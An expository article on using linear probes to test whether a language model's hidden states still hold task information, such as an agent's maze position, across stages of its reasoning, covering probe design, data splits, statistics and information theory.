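# Linear Probes for Testing Whether Information Survives a Model's Reasoning Steps

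## Hidden states, reasoning steps and linear probes

A linear probe is a small statistical model that researchers train to predict a chosen fact from a neural network's internal activity, while the network stays fixed. If the probe predicts the fact well on examples outside its training data, the internal activity carried information about that fact. Researchers have used probes since the mid-2010s to study what neural networks represent and at which point in their processing. Many language models now write out long reasoning before they answer, and probes can also test whether information from the start of that reasoning is still readable at the end.

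In *The belief-action gap in language model agents*, Okcu, Wang and colleagues (2026) gave the language model GPT-OSS-20B a 9-by-9 maze written as text, with symbols for the walls, a key, a locked door, the goal and the agent. The model wrote out its reasoning and then chose one of four moves, using a median of 1,480 tokens (words or pieces of words) of reasoning per decision. A good move depends on the agent's position, which the prompt shows, so the question is whether the model still holds that information when it chooses. Each decision began from a fresh prompt with the current grid and no record of earlier moves, so the question is about a single stretch of reasoning, not memory across the whole game.

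### Tokens, layers and the residual stream

Before a language model processes text, a tokenizer cuts it into tokens from a fixed vocabulary. The GPT-OSS vocabulary has 201,088 entries, according to OpenAI's *gpt-oss-120b & gpt-oss-20b Model Card* (2025). When the text contains a grid, a tokenizer may merge neighbouring symbols into one token. In *A Behavioural and Representational Evaluation of Goal-Directedness in Language Model Agents*, Arghal, Chen and colleagues (2026) wrote their grids so that each cell was exactly one token. Okcu and colleagues adapted their grid world.

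The model turns each token into a vector, a list of numbers, and passes it through a stack of layers. GPT-OSS-20B has 24 layers and vectors of 2,880 numbers. The vector at one token and one layer is a hidden state. A median decision in the maze takes 1,480 reasoning tokens, which alone produce 24 × 1,480, or 35,520, hidden states. A probe typically takes its input from one or a handful of them. The token position and layer that supply this input are called the readout site.

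GPT-OSS, like most current language models, is a transformer. The layers of a transformer add to the vector they receive and do not replace it. Leaving aside some rescaling, the hidden state after layer ℓ is

h(ℓ) = h(ℓ−1) + attention(ℓ) + MLP(ℓ)

where the MLP, or multilayer perceptron, is a small nonlinear network that transforms each token's vector separately. Applied repeatedly, the equation makes every hidden state the sum of the original token vector and everything the layers so far have added. Elhage, Nanda and colleagues (2021), in *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits*, call this running sum the residual stream and treat it as the channel through which layers communicate. Whatever one layer writes there persists unless a later layer removes it by writing the negative. They saw hints that some components do exactly this, perhaps to free up room.

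Attention moves information between tokens. At the current token, an attention head computes a query vector and compares it with a key vector from each token so far. It converts these comparisons into weights and adds a weighted sum of the tokens' value vectors to the current token's residual stream. In a model that generates text, information moves only from earlier tokens to later ones. The prompt's hidden states therefore don't change as the model generates reasoning tokens, and an attention head at the last reasoning token can still retrieve the agent's position from the part of the prompt that shows it.

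Information that a probe can't recover from a reasoning token may still be available to the model elsewhere. Dimofte, Bau and colleagues (2026) found in *Model Internals Speak Volumes* that their probes recovered little of a grid's layout from individual reasoning tokens. They partly blamed the probe's design, but also noted that the model has little need to carry the whole layout at every token when it can attend back to the prompt. This direct access varies by layer. According to OpenAI, attention in GPT-OSS alternates between layers that reach the full context and layers that reach only 128 tokens. A thousand tokens into the reasoning, half of the layers can no longer reach the prompt directly and depend on what nearer tokens have picked up from it.

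### Progress through layers and progress through tokens

One hidden state can come later than another because it is at a higher layer of the same token or because it is at a later token in the text. Probing every layer at one token shows how the model builds up and overwrites information in a single forward pass, while probing one layer at successive tokens shows what changes as the model writes. The two are easy to confuse. If a fact were easy to decode at layer 15 but only weakly decodable by layer 24, and this were equally true at every token, the decline would not be evidence that the reasoning had erased anything.

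The equation above also limits how the two directions connect. Attention in a given layer reads the output of the layer below it, at the current token and at earlier ones. If a result first appears after layer 20, the first 20 layers of every later token therefore cannot read it directly. It can reach them only through the text, when the model writes a token that carries the result and that token enters at the first layer.

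A chain of thought, the reasoning text that a model writes before its answer, uses this loop. Pengmei, Mavromatis and colleagues (2025), in *The Kinetics of Reasoning*, measured the benefit by training 12-layer transformers from scratch on artificial puzzles. One model learned to give only the answer, and another with the same architecture learned to write the intermediate steps first. They tested both on puzzles about entities that had appeared in training only as isolated facts. When sorting three entities by an attribute, the step-writing model reached 92% accuracy and the answer-only model 18%. On chains of lookups, such as finding the country in which a person's employer has its headquarters, the answer-only model failed to generalise at all. Both models failed at finding the one entity that met several conditions.

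A model's chain of thought is evidence of what information it still holds, but the text may not match the computation. Pengmei and colleagues found that early in training their models often gave correct answers while skipping or contradicting the written steps. A model might also keep track of its position without mentioning it. Latent reasoning has no words to read, since the model carries its reasoning from step to step as vectors. With either form of reasoning, experimenters choose defined stages, such as just before the reasoning, after a given step, or just before the answer, and compare what information a probe can recover at each.

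### How a linear probe works

For a fact with a fixed set of possible values, a linear probe computes

p = softmax(Wh + b)

Here h is the hidden state, W is a matrix with one row of weights for each possible value, and b holds one offset for each value. For each value, the probe multiplies each number in the hidden state by the corresponding weight in that value's row, then adds the products and the offset to get a score. The softmax function turns the scores into probabilities. The agent in the maze can stand on 39 cells, so a linear probe for its position that reads one GPT-OSS hidden state has 39 rows of 2,880 weights, or 112,320 in all. A probe for a numerical fact, such as the agent's coordinates, omits the softmax. It is an ordinary linear regression, ŷ = Wh + b, with one output for the row coordinate and one for the column.

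To train the probe, researchers run the model on many examples, save the hidden states at the readout site and label each with the true fact. They adjust W and b to reduce the prediction error but keep the model's own weights frozen, so training the probe does not change the hidden states. They then score the probe on held-out examples, because a probe with 112,320 weights could easily memorise its training examples, and the maze has only 142 possible combinations of position, key and door. Researchers separately examine how much a probe can learn without help from the model, using control tasks with randomly assigned labels.

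Probing requires a model's hidden states, but users of commercial chatbots receive only text. Published studies therefore mostly use open-weight models, whose parameters anyone can download and run. OpenAI released one such model, GPT-OSS-20B, in August 2025, and it runs on a machine with 16 gigabytes of memory. All three grid-world studies above probe it, and Dimofte and colleagues also probe a second open-weight model, Qwen3.6-35B-A3B. A company can probe its own closed models, but outsiders cannot repeat the work. Results from a 20-billion-parameter model may not hold for much larger ones.

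### Reading the scores

Accuracy is the share of held-out examples on which the probe's top choice is correct. It means little without a chance level, which is 2.56% for guessing among 39 cells. The position probe that Okcu and colleagues used, a small nonlinear network rather than a linear probe, identified the exact cell in 34.8% of cases before reasoning and 13.1% after it. Both figures are far above chance but too low to be much use for navigation.

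Uniform guessing is too easy a baseline to beat when some values are more common than others. If a door is closed in 80% of the examples, a probe that always predicts "closed" scores 80% without using the hidden state. Dimofte and colleagues therefore report balanced accuracy, the average of the accuracies for each value. Chance is then 25% for a choice among four moves and 50% for whether the goal is to the left or right.

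Accuracy also counts a near miss as a failure. For positions on a grid, researchers often supplement it with the Manhattan distance, which is the number of rows plus the number of columns between the predicted cell and the true one. A guess of row 1, column 3 for an agent at row 2, column 1 is off by three. The probe of Okcu and colleagues found the agent's approximate position far more reliably than its exact cell. Its top choice lay within one step of the true cell in 95.5% of cases before reasoning and 60.8% after. A cell and its neighbours make up at most five of the 39 cells, so blind guessing would come that close at most 13% of the time.

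For regressions the usual score is R-squared:

R² = 1 − Σ(y − ŷ)² / Σ(y − ȳ)²

where y is the true value, ŷ the prediction and ȳ the average of the true values. A perfect probe scores 1, and one that always predicts the average scores 0. On held-out data the score can be negative. Because the denominator depends on how widely the true values vary, the same typical error in cells gives a lower R² on a small grid than on a large one, which makes comparisons across grid sizes treacherous.

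### Why the reader is linear

A more flexible probe usually scores higher, but some of that score may come from the probe's own computation. For this reason, *Real-Time Progress Prediction in Reasoning Language Models* (2025) uses only linear probes to test whether hidden states reveal how far a model has got through its reasoning.

A hidden state can contain information that a linear probe cannot fully extract. Suppose two numbers in the state are each either +1 or −1, and the probe has to determine whether they match. Multiplying the two numbers always gives the right answer. But a linear probe can only compare a weighted sum of them with a threshold, and any choice of weights and threshold misclassifies at least one of the four combinations.

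Another argument for linear probes comes from the model's architecture. Elhage and colleagues describe each layer as taking its input from the residual stream through a linear map. The next layer could therefore directly pick out any fact that a linear probe can. This argument is limited because layers then apply nonlinear operations and can extract more than a linear probe can. In *Understanding AI from the Inside*, a survey of research on the inner workings of neural networks, Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026) conclude that treating concepts as straight directions in the space of hidden states is a useful approximation with known exceptions. Researchers also disagree about how complex a probe should be. Some want the simplest probe and others the most accurate one, and Dimofte and colleagues report both a linear and a nonlinear probe.

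The term "probe" goes back to Alain and Bengio's *Understanding intermediate layers using linear classifier probes* (2016), one of several studies from those years that trained classifiers on hidden states. Alain and Bengio worked with image classifiers and fitted a separate linear classifier at many layers. In ResNet-50, a widely used image network, the probes' error in naming the pictured object fell from 99% at the input to 31% after the last block of layers. No layer can add information about the picture, so the error fell because the later layers had rearranged the information into a form that a linear classifier could use. Alain and Bengio gave the example of a person deciding whether to run from a lion, who would find a photograph of it much easier to use than a printout of the image file's raw bytes, though both contain the same information.

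### Present, linearly readable, retained, used

Alain and Bengio's method measures how well a linear classifier can extract information about some factor from a part of a model. They described it as a way to ask whether the information is present there, which is a broader question. For a reasoning agent, there are four claims to distinguish.

The agent's position is *present* in a hidden state if the state carries any information about it, in any form. It is *linearly readable* if a linear probe can predict it on held-out examples better than suitable controls. If a linear probe succeeds, the position is also present, but it may still be present if the probe fails, as the toy case illustrates. Barez and colleagues list inferring absence from low accuracy as a misuse of probing.

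The position is *retained* if the same kind of probe can still read it at a later stage. Retention describes the site being probed, not the model as a whole. The maze probe's accuracy fell from 34.8% on the last three tokens of the prompt to 13.1% on the last three tokens of the reasoning. The hidden states at the grid's tokens had not changed, and the model could still attend to them when choosing its move.

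The position is *used* if changing or removing it inside the model changes the move in the way expected from the new information. For example, if an experimenter alters the hidden states so that they place the agent on the other side of the goal, a model that uses the position should turn around. Testing for use requires an intervention like this, because a probe may accurately decode information that is left over from earlier processing and that no later computation reads.

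## How a stage-by-stage probing experiment is built

When a probe scores lower at a later stage of a model's reasoning, the drop may reflect a real change in the hidden states, but it may also come from how the researchers labelled the fact, lined up the reasoning texts (traces), chose the tokens, split the data or reused their probes.

### Choosing the fact

A probe needs a correct label for every example, so researchers favour tasks in which a program can supply the labels. In a grid world, for example, the simulator tracks the agent's position. Chun, Polo and Chung (2026), in *Emergent Manifold Separability during Reasoning in Large Language Models*, generated the labels first and the text afterwards. For one task, they sampled which eligibility criteria an applicant should meet, picked ages, incomes and thresholds to fit, and turned these into a paragraph. For another, they built 256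 nested logical expressions, exactly half of them true.

Some facts change during a trace, while others stay fixed. In *Mechanistic Evidence for Faithfulness Decay in Chain-of-Thought Reasoning* (2026), one probe target was the number of brackets still open in a bracket-matching puzzle, which changes as the model works through it. When a fact changes, researchers have to decide whether a probe late in the trace should predict the current value or the original one. If the model has correctly updated its count from two to five, a probe for the original value may suggest that the model has lost track of the count.

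The label should also match the form in which the model holds the information. In *Transformers Linearly Represent Highly Structured World Models*, Kniazev and Fijalkow (2026) trained a small transformer to solve Sudoku puzzles. Linear probes for the digit in each cell levelled off at 80% accuracy, while probes for whether a digit already appeared in a given row, column or box reached 100% in the middle layers. Spatial labels raise the same problem, since a position can be defined relative to the grid or to the agent.

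### Lining up traces of different lengths

In the maze experiment of Okcu and colleagues, the middle half of the traces ran from 642 to 2,605 tokens and the longest had 9,733, so the 1,000th token lies beyond the end of some traces and near the beginning of others. Short traces also drop out at later positions when traces are compared at a fixed token or step number. The remaining traces probably come from harder problems, and a probe may do worse on those for reasons unrelated to retention. Testing only traces that reach every stage removes this effect.

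One way to align traces is to make the model write fixed text markers. Chun and colleagues told their models to work through each logical expression in a set format, with a header for every sub-expression and a line beginning "Result:". They took the hidden state at the last token of each marker, before the model wrote the result, so that the probe could not pick up an answer already in the text. But models do not always comply, and GPT-OSS-20B followed the format strictly in only 192 of 256 outputs. An imposed format may also change the reasoning that researchers want to study. *LLM Reasoning as Trajectories* (2026) trained probes to recognise step numbers from "Step X:" markers, and at their best layer these probes reached at least 84% accuracy on free-form reasoning. This is some evidence that the markers have a limited effect, but facts about the task may behave differently from step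 numbers.

Splitting a trace into sentences requires careful rules but no special format. Okcu and colleagues split traces at blank lines and after closing punctuation, made exceptions for decimals, coordinates and abbreviations, and merged fragments of fewer than ten characters with a neighbour. This gave them 153,622 units. Sentences at the same position in different traces may still serve quite different purposes.

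Researchers can also divide each trace into equal fractions, as *Real-Time Progress Prediction in Reasoning Language Models* does with ten bins. Every trace then has every stage, but the same stage can cover different phases of the reasoning in different traces. Okcu and colleagues located the point in each trace after which the model's preferred move no longer changed. The median point was 32% of the way through a trace for the shortest quarter of traces and 60% for the longest quarter. A stage set at 45% would therefore combine short traces, in most of which the model had already decided, with long traces, in most of which it had not.

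Trace length can also affect probes directly. The linear probes in the progress study identified the correct tenth of the trace 27% to 36% of the time, against 10% by chance, so hidden states carry some information about position in the text. On traces longer than any in the training data, the accuracy of the best probe for Qwen3-4B fell from 36% to 21%. If a task fact correlates with position, a probe may rely on that correlation at some stages and fail at others where it no longer holds.

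### Choosing tokens and saving hidden states

Ideally, the readout uses the same kind of token at every stage. To decode the whole grid, Arghal and colleagues read the same three formatting markers before and after the reasoning. Okcu and colleagues took their later reading from the end of the reasoning, where the wording can vary from trace to trace. That variation adds noise at the later stage and could explain some of the drop in their scores.

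Probing a single token can also make information seem absent when other tokens carry it. In *Reasoning Theater*, Boppana, Ma and colleagues (2026) tried to predict the final answers of two large reasoning models from partial traces. Linear probes on single tokens stayed near chance, but probes that combined tokens and learned which to weight most heavily succeeded. The researchers attribute this to the model updating its answer at particular tokens, which makes an arbitrary token in a long trace unlikely to carry the answer.

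When a readout site covers several tokens, researchers can concatenate the hidden states or average them. Okcu and colleagues concatenated three vectors of 2,880 numbers into one of 8,640. Concatenation preserves which token carried which information, but with three tokens it triples the number of probe weights, which raises the risk of overfitting. Averaging keeps the input small but dilutes information that only a few tokens carry. For example, a signal at one token of a twelve-token sentence shrinks to a twelfth of its size.

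Averaging can also make a probe sensitive to text length. In *Decomposing and Detecting Shared Error Across Models* (2026), the probes took as input the difference between the averaged hidden states of two paired texts. This difference was almost exactly the last-token difference divided by the text's length. When the researchers removed the division, the share of claims that one probe labelled true on one dataset dropped from 66% to 55%. If a model's sentences grow longer as it reasons, averaging could shift a probe's predictions even though the informative token has not changed.

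Researchers usually save the hidden states in two passes. The model first writes the whole trace, and the researchers then run the finished text through it once and record the states they need. Because each token attends only to earlier ones, the second pass reproduces the hidden states from generation. Saving every state is rarely practical. For the 2.37 million reasoning tokens that Okcu and colleagues analysed in one part of their study, the hidden states from all 24 layers would take up about 330 gigabytes at two bytes per number.

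Researchers must also decide which runs to keep. *Do Latent-CoT Models Think Step-by-Step?* (2026) uses only runs in which the model answered correctly. This suits a study of how a successful computation works, but it discards the runs in which a lost fact might have caused an error.

### Splitting the data

Splitting examples randomly into training and test sets is risky when the same situation occurs many times, because it can end up in both sets. Okcu and colleagues recorded 3,194 decisions in one fixed maze with 142 possible states, so each state came up at least 22 times on average. The prompts contain no history, so each time a maze state recurs, the model gets the same prompt and, apart from rounding, has the same hidden states before reasoning.

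Under a random split, the test set would contain exact copies of the pre-reasoning probe's training examples, so the probe could score highly by memorising them. After reasoning, few or no examples would be exact copies, because the model samples a new trace each time. The score would therefore fall even if the agent's position were equally readable at both stages. Okcu and colleagues avoided this by assigning 80% of the states to training and 20% to testing, with every occurrence of a state on the same side. For other tasks, the unit assigned to each side may be a scene or a puzzle, and all traces sampled from it belong on the same side.

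A state-disjoint split must still keep every label in the training data, because a classifier can't learn to predict a cell if all of that cell's states are in the test set. The maze has far more states than cells, so a test state will usually share its cell with some training state.

Every stage must use the same split of traces into training and test sets. The hidden states of one trace are likely to resemble each other across stages, so a trace used to train the stage 1 probe should not be used to test that probe at stage 4. *Two Distinct Dynamic Modes Subtend the Detection of Unexpected Sounds*, a study of brain recordings, applies this rule when it tests classifiers at times other than the one they were trained on.

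Besides the training and test data, researchers need a third portion of the data to choose a layer or decide when to stop training. The latent-reasoning study trains a separate probe for every location, depth and label, or 416 probes for an input of four items. If researchers picked the best of several hundred probes by their test scores, luck alone would inflate the result. The study instead uses 64% of the examples for training, 16% for choosing among versions of each probe and 20% for the final test.

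### Fresh and transferred probes

The central choice is whether to train a new probe at each stage or to train one at a single stage and apply it unchanged at the others. A new probe tests whether the fact is linearly readable at that stage. A transferred probe tests whether the model still stores the fact along the same directions in the space of hidden states. If the model moves the fact to new directions, a transferred probe may miss it even though a new probe can still find it.

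Researchers who report a loss should therefore specify which kind of probe they used. Arghal and colleagues found that the accuracy of their decoded grid maps fell from 75% before reasoning to 60% after it. In the main text, they write that their experiments use probes trained on pre-reasoning hidden states unless otherwise stated, and they note no exception there for this comparison. If the same probe produced both scores, some or all of the fall could reflect a change in how the hidden states encode the map rather than a loss of information.

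A third option is to train one probe on a mixture of stages. Boppana and colleagues trained theirs on randomly chosen opening portions of traces and then applied it throughout. Such a probe favours the format the stages share. Unless the researchers reweight the training examples, it can also favour long traces, because a trace with 50 steps supplies ten times as many examples as one with five.

#### Standardising the features

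Before fitting a probe, researchers usually standardise each feature by subtracting its mean and dividing by its standard deviation, both calculated from the training examples only. If a new probe is trained at each stage, it needs its own means and standard deviations, because the typical size of a feature may change as the model reasons.

There are two reasonable ways to standardize the inputs of a probe trained at one stage and applied at another. Keeping the original mean and standard deviation tests whether the format is strictly unchanged. Recomputing them at the new stage corrects for an overall shift or stretch, so it tests only whether the directions persist. The two methods can give very different results. If the average hidden state drifts, a probe that keeps the original values may assign nearly every example to one class, even though the classes are as far apart as before.

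#### When the balance of labels changes

The Sudoku study contains a clear example of a false loss. Kniazev and Fijalkow trained probes at the end of the puzzle's clues to predict whether a digit already appeared in each row, column and box. They then applied these probes unchanged as the model filled in the grid. A prediction counted as correct only if all 27 answers for a digit were right, and accuracy by this measure fell towards zero.

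The information was still there, but the best threshold for answering "present" had shifted while the probes' offsets stayed fixed. The threshold shifted because many digits are missing from many rows, columns and boxes at the start, but almost every digit is present almost everywhere near the end. Kniazev and Fijalkow therefore also computed the area under the curve (AUC), the probability that a probe scores a random positive example higher than a random negative one. AUC does not depend on the threshold, and for the middle layers it stayed at about 1.0, a perfect score, throughout the solution.

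If a fact is fixed within each trace and every stage uses the same traces, its class balance stays the same across stages. If the fact can change within a trace, the balance can shift, so researchers can report AUC or balanced accuracy. They can also refit only the offset b at the new stage, keeping the weights W fixed, to distinguish a misplaced threshold from a changed direction.

### The train-by-test table

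King and Dehaene (2014), in *Characterizing the dynamics of mental representations*, described a method that neuroscientists use on brain recordings, which combines fresh and transferred probes. Neuroscientists train a classifier at each moment of the recording and test it at every moment. The scores form a square table with a row for each training time and a column for each test time. For a reasoning model, the rows and columns are stages instead of times. The diagonal contains the scores of the fresh probes, and the other cells contain the scores of the transferred ones.

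If storage is stable, scores are high throughout the table. If the model re-encodes the fact, scores stay high on the diagonal but are lower elsewhere. If the fact is lost from the readout site, scores on the diagonal fall, and probes from earlier stages also fail in the later columns. In King and Dehaene's simulations, the diagonal alone could not distinguish between a steady code, a chain of changing codes, and a code that disappeared and later returned, but the rest of the table separated them easily.

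Asymmetry between the off-diagonal cells may reflect noise, because transfer tends to work better from a clean stage to a noisy one than the other way round. *The representational dynamics of task and object processing in humans* therefore treats failed transfer as evidence of a new format only on the assumption that noise is stable. Poorly aligned traces blur the table in both directions. King and Dehaene prefer AUC to accuracy because a transferred classifier may put every example in the same class.

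Some transferred probes score below chance. In *Linear representations in language models can change dramatically over a conversation*, Lampinen, Li and colleagues (2026) trained a linear probe to tell factually correct answers from incorrect ones in Google's Gemma 3 model, with no earlier conversation in the prompt. When they then told the model that it was "opposite day" and showed it a few reversed answers, the probe rated false answers as more factual than true ones. If a label has only two values and the probe is reliably wrong, the distinction is still present, but with its sign reversed.

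Lampinen and colleagues next added opposite-day examples to the probe's training data. The direction still flipped during role-played conversations, but only for questions about the conversation's topic. It remained roughly stable on general questions, so a transfer test using only those would have missed the change.

### A worked example

The numbers in this example are invented. A model receives 400 scenes in which the goal lies north, east, south or west of the agent, with 100 for each direction. It writes five traces per scene, 2,000 in all. Stage 1 is the end of the prompt, stage 2 is the end of the model's description of the scene, stage 3 is the end of its comparison of routes, and stage 4 is the token just before its answer. The researchers train probes to predict the goal's direction on 320 scenes and test them on the other 80, 20 for each direction. Each score therefore covers 400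 traces, and chance accuracy is 25%.

In case A, the accuracies in per cent are:

| Trained at | Tested at 1 | Tested at 2 | Tested at 3 | Tested at 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stage 1 | 91 | 79 | 44 | 27 |
| Stage 2 | 77 | 90 | 65 | 33 |
| Stage 3 | 42 | 67 | 89 | 81 |
| Stage 4 | 28 | 35 | 79 | 87 |

In case B they are:

| Trained at | Tested at 1 | Tested at 2 | Tested at 3 | Tested at 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
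| Stage 1 | 91 | 79 | 44 | 27 |
| Stage 2 | 76 | 78 | 42 | 26 |
| Stage 3 | 40 | 39 | 43 | 27 |
| Stage 4 | 26 | 25 | 27 | 28 |

The top rows are identical, so researchers who trained one probe at stage 1 and applied it to the later stages would see the direction vanish in both cases. On the diagonals, where a fresh probe is trained at each stage, scores fall between stages 1 and 4 by 4 points in case A and by 63 points in case B.

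#### The interval for a difference

Miller (2024), in *Adding Error Bars to Evals*, sets out formulas for comparing two language models on the same questions, and they apply equally to two probes on the same traces. Each trace gets a difference d. It is −1 if only the stage 1 probe is right, +1 if only the stage 4 probe is right, and 0 if both are right or both are wrong. Suppose that in case A 30 traces have a difference of −1, 14 have +1 and 356 have 0. The mean is −16/400, or −4 points. The standard error is

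SE = √(Var(d) / n) = √(0.108 / 400) ≈ 1.65 points

and the 95% interval, the mean plus or minus 1.96 standard errors, runs from −7.2 to −0.8 points. Treating the two accuracies as if they came from separate sets of traces would give a standard error of 2.2 points.

The interval excludes zero, but it assumes that the 400 traces are independent. The five traces from one scene share a prompt, so if the stage 4 probe misreads one of them it will probably misread others. Scenes are therefore the natural clusters. With m traces in every cluster and an average correlation ρ between their differences, Miller's clustered formula reduces to

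SE(clustered) = SE × √(1 + (m − 1)ρ)

If ρ is 0.3, the standard error grows to 2.4 points and the interval runs from −8.8 to +0.8, so the data are now consistent with no loss. If ρ were 1, the five traces would provide no more information than one trace.

On DROP, a reading test with many questions about each passage, Miller found that the clustered standard error was three times the naive one. Researchers can also get a confidence interval by bootstrapping, which means drawing whole clusters at random with replacement, recomputing the difference, and repeating this many times.

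The right cluster depends on what the examples share. For several of their measurements, Okcu and colleagues resampled whole trajectories, each the sequence of decisions from one attempt at the maze. This accounts for similarity between successive decisions, but not for states that recur in different trajectories. Before reasoning, a recurring state always gives the probe the same input, so the probe is right every time or wrong every time. Their held-out set had 762 decisions but at most about 28 states. The standard error of the 34.8% position accuracy is 1.7 points if decisions are treated as independent, but roughly 9 if only states are. The fall to 13.1% is therefore less certain than it would be with 762 independent decisions. The larger fall in how often the probe came within one step of the true cell also suggests that accuracy declined.

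#### The verdicts

In case A, the model re-encoded the direction. Fresh probes lost at most about nine points, yet probes trained at stage 1 scored near chance at stage 4, and vice versa. Transfer between neighbouring stages partly worked, with scores of 65% to 81%, so the format seems to have changed gradually. The direction was retained in the sense that a fresh linear probe could still decode it, but the table cannot show whether the model carried it forward or retrieved it again from the prompt.

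In case B, linear probes could no longer detect the direction at the readout site by stage 4. Assuming the same correlation within scenes and plausible counts for the paired differences, the interval for the change in accuracy is about −71 to −55 points. The fresh probe's 28% accuracy at stage 4 is indistinguishable from chance, and probes from earlier stages do no better there. Up to stage 3, the stage 1 probe did as well as the fresh ones, which suggests that the direction faded without changing format.

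## What theory says a fall in probe accuracy can mean

In case B, linear probes could no longer recover the goal's direction by stage 4. Whether the hidden state still held the direction depends on whether "held" means that some conceivable method could recover it or that a particular kind of probe can. Information theory has a separate measure for each meaning.

### Mutual information

The mutual information between a fact and a hidden state is the average amount by which learning the state reduces uncertainty about the fact:

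I(Y; S) = H(Y) − H(Y | S)

Here Y is the fact, S is the hidden state, and H is entropy, which measures uncertainty in bits. H(Y) = −Σ p(y) log₂ p(y) is the uncertainty about the fact without knowing the state, and H(Y | S) is the average uncertainty that remains after knowing it. If an agent is equally likely to stand on any of 39 cells, H(Y) is log₂ 39, or 5.29 bits. A state that determines the cell has 5.29 bits of mutual information with it, and a state independent of the cell has none. Mutual information includes everything about the fact that could be read from the state, however complicated the method.

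Mutual information obeys a rule called the data processing inequality. If a step computes a new state S₂ from the previous state S₁ alone, then

I(Y; S₂) ≤ I(Y; S₁)

A step that takes only the previous state as input cannot add information about the original input, even if it adds random noise. If the previous state has lost some of that information, the step cannot restore it.

The rule applies to a purely recurrent network, which compresses the prompt into one vector and then updates only that vector. It applies to a latent-reasoning model only if each step receives nothing but the previous vector. In such a chain, information lost at step 3 cannot return at step 4. So if a probe reads a fact at step 4, every earlier step held at least as much information about that fact as step 4 did, even if probes failed at those earlier steps.

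### Why a transformer's tokens do not form a chain

The last token of a transformer's reasoning is not a link in such a chain, because it can attend directly to the prompt. A reasoning token could carry full information about the agent's position even if the token before it carried none. Decodability can therefore fall and then rise again over successive tokens.

Information can also reach the answer through the written reasoning. In *Ceiling of a Task*, He, Fan and colleagues (2026) erased the reasoning text of open-weight models on two sets of mathematics problems, and accuracy fell by 52 to 82 percentage points. Shuffling the sentences did not lower accuracy, but shuffling the tokens lowered it as much as erasing the text did. The models could evidently use the sentences in any order, so the answer did not depend on a state passed from each sentence to the next.

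Attention spreads information this way even in untrained networks. In *A Closer Look at Language Model Introspection*, Rubin, Timmel and colleagues (2026) gave networks with random weights a list of nine numbered sentences and added a random vector to the hidden states of one sentence. They then trained a linear probe at later tokens to identify the altered sentence. The probe was right 31.5% of the time just after the list and 21.5% of the time 256 tokens later, compared with 11.1% by chance. The altered states did not change over those 256 tokens, so the probe's accuracy fell with distance even though the information was still intact at its source.

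The data processing inequality does hold at the very end of a forward pass, where the model computes a score for each possible next token from the final hidden state alone. If a probe reads the right answer from that hidden state and the model gives a wrong one, the model has not necessarily discarded the information, though people often infer that it has. *Decodable In-Context State and Model Output Across Training* (Ravulapalli and Chadha, 2026) gives a counterexample in which the hidden state equals the correct answer, 0 or 1. The model gives option 0 a score of 0 and option 1 a score of the correct answer minus 2. Option 0 always scores higher, so the model is wrong whenever the answer is 1. But option 1 scores −2 when the answer is 0 and −1 when it is 1, so the scores still contain all the information.

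Ravulapalli and Chadha also tested this on Pythia-1.4B, a small open model, by asking it to recall which of several tasks belonged to a named entity. On 193 trials that the fully trained model got wrong, a decoder trained on the hidden state did not detectably outperform one trained on the scores. The decoders had only 20 training examples per class, so the test could have missed a moderate loss of information.

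### The argument that nothing is missing

In *Information-Theoretic Probing for Linguistic Structure*, Pimentel, Valvoda and colleagues (2020) used the data processing inequality to criticize probing. They studied BERT, a language model that converts each word of a sentence into a vector that depends on the surrounding words. BERT computes its vectors from the sentence alone, so they cannot contain more information about a label, such as a word's part of speech, than the sentence does. If no two sentences produce the same vectors, one could in principle recover the sentence from its vectors, so the vectors must contain exactly as much information about the label as the sentence. A perfect probe would then measure how much information sentences contain about parts of speech, and we would learn nothing about BERT from it.

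The argument assumes that different inputs always produce different vectors. Pimentel and colleagues considered this assumption mild because two real-valued vectors are extremely unlikely to be identical. Nikolaou, Mencattini and colleagues (2025) have since proved a version of it for transformers that generate text, in *Language Models are Injective and Hence Invertible*. Two different texts produce different hidden states at their last token, with probability one over the random starting weights and after any finite number of ordinary training steps. The proof relies on the distance between the two states varying so smoothly with the weights that it is either zero for all weights or zero only on a negligible set. One choice of weights that gives the two texts different states is enough to rule out the first case. Nikolaou, Mencattini and colleagues also found no identical states in about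 five billion comparisons between real prompts.

In the maze experiment, the text before the last reasoning token includes the prompt, which shows the agent's position. If the theorem applies, the hidden state at that token has full mutual information with the position, as the hidden state before the reasoning did. A loss of mutual information then cannot explain the fall in the probe's accuracy.

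The theorem may not hold exactly in practice, for two reasons. First, it assumes smooth components, but GPT-OSS-20B routes each token to a few of its many subnetworks, which is a discrete choice. Second, computers round numbers, so two states that are very close can become identical, and the difference between them is then lost. *Transformers need glasses! Information over-squashing in language tasks* (2024) proves that, under certain conditions, the last-token states of two texts that differ only in a repeated final token become arbitrarily close as the texts grow longer.

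Even where the information survives, extracting it may be impractical. Nikolaou and colleagues wrote an algorithm that reconstructed 20-token prompts perfectly from the hidden states of GPT-2 Small, in 28 seconds on average. But the algorithm needs the states at every position of a layer, and the researchers leave efficient recovery from the last state alone to future work.

### Usable information

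Xu, Zhao and colleagues (2020), in *A Theory of Usable Information Under Computational Constraints*, begin with a similar problem. An encrypted message has high mutual information with the sender's plans, because unlimited computation could decrypt it, but it is useless to someone who can't break the code. They therefore define information relative to a predictive family V, the set of predictors that someone is able to use. The uncertainty that remains is the lowest average log loss that any predictor in the family can achieve:

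H_V(Y | S) = min over f in V of the average of −log₂ f[S](Y)

where f[S](Y) is the probability that predictor f assigns to the true value after reading the state. (Strictly, the minimum is an infimum, a value that predictors may approach without reaching.) Usable information is the improvement over the family's best prediction without the state:

I_V(S → Y) = H_V(Y | ∅) − H_V(Y | S)

If V contains every possible function, usable information equals mutual information. If V contains only linear regressions with a fixed Gaussian error, usable information equals R² times the variance of the fact, up to the choice of units. The scores researchers already report for coordinate probes therefore measure usable information.

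Processing can increase usable information, which does not obey the data processing inequality. Decrypting a message adds nothing to its mutual information with the plans it describes, but lets an ordinary reader learn much more about them. A model's layers and reasoning steps can also make information easier to use without adding any. *Reasoning as State Transition* (2026) tracked probe accuracy as models generated their reasoning, and found that for strong models on hard reasoning tasks, probe accuracy ended well above where it started. The text of a logic puzzle already determines its answer, so the reasoning cannot have added mutual information with the answer, but it made the answer easier for a probe to read. On a simple reasoning task, probe accuracy tended to fall.

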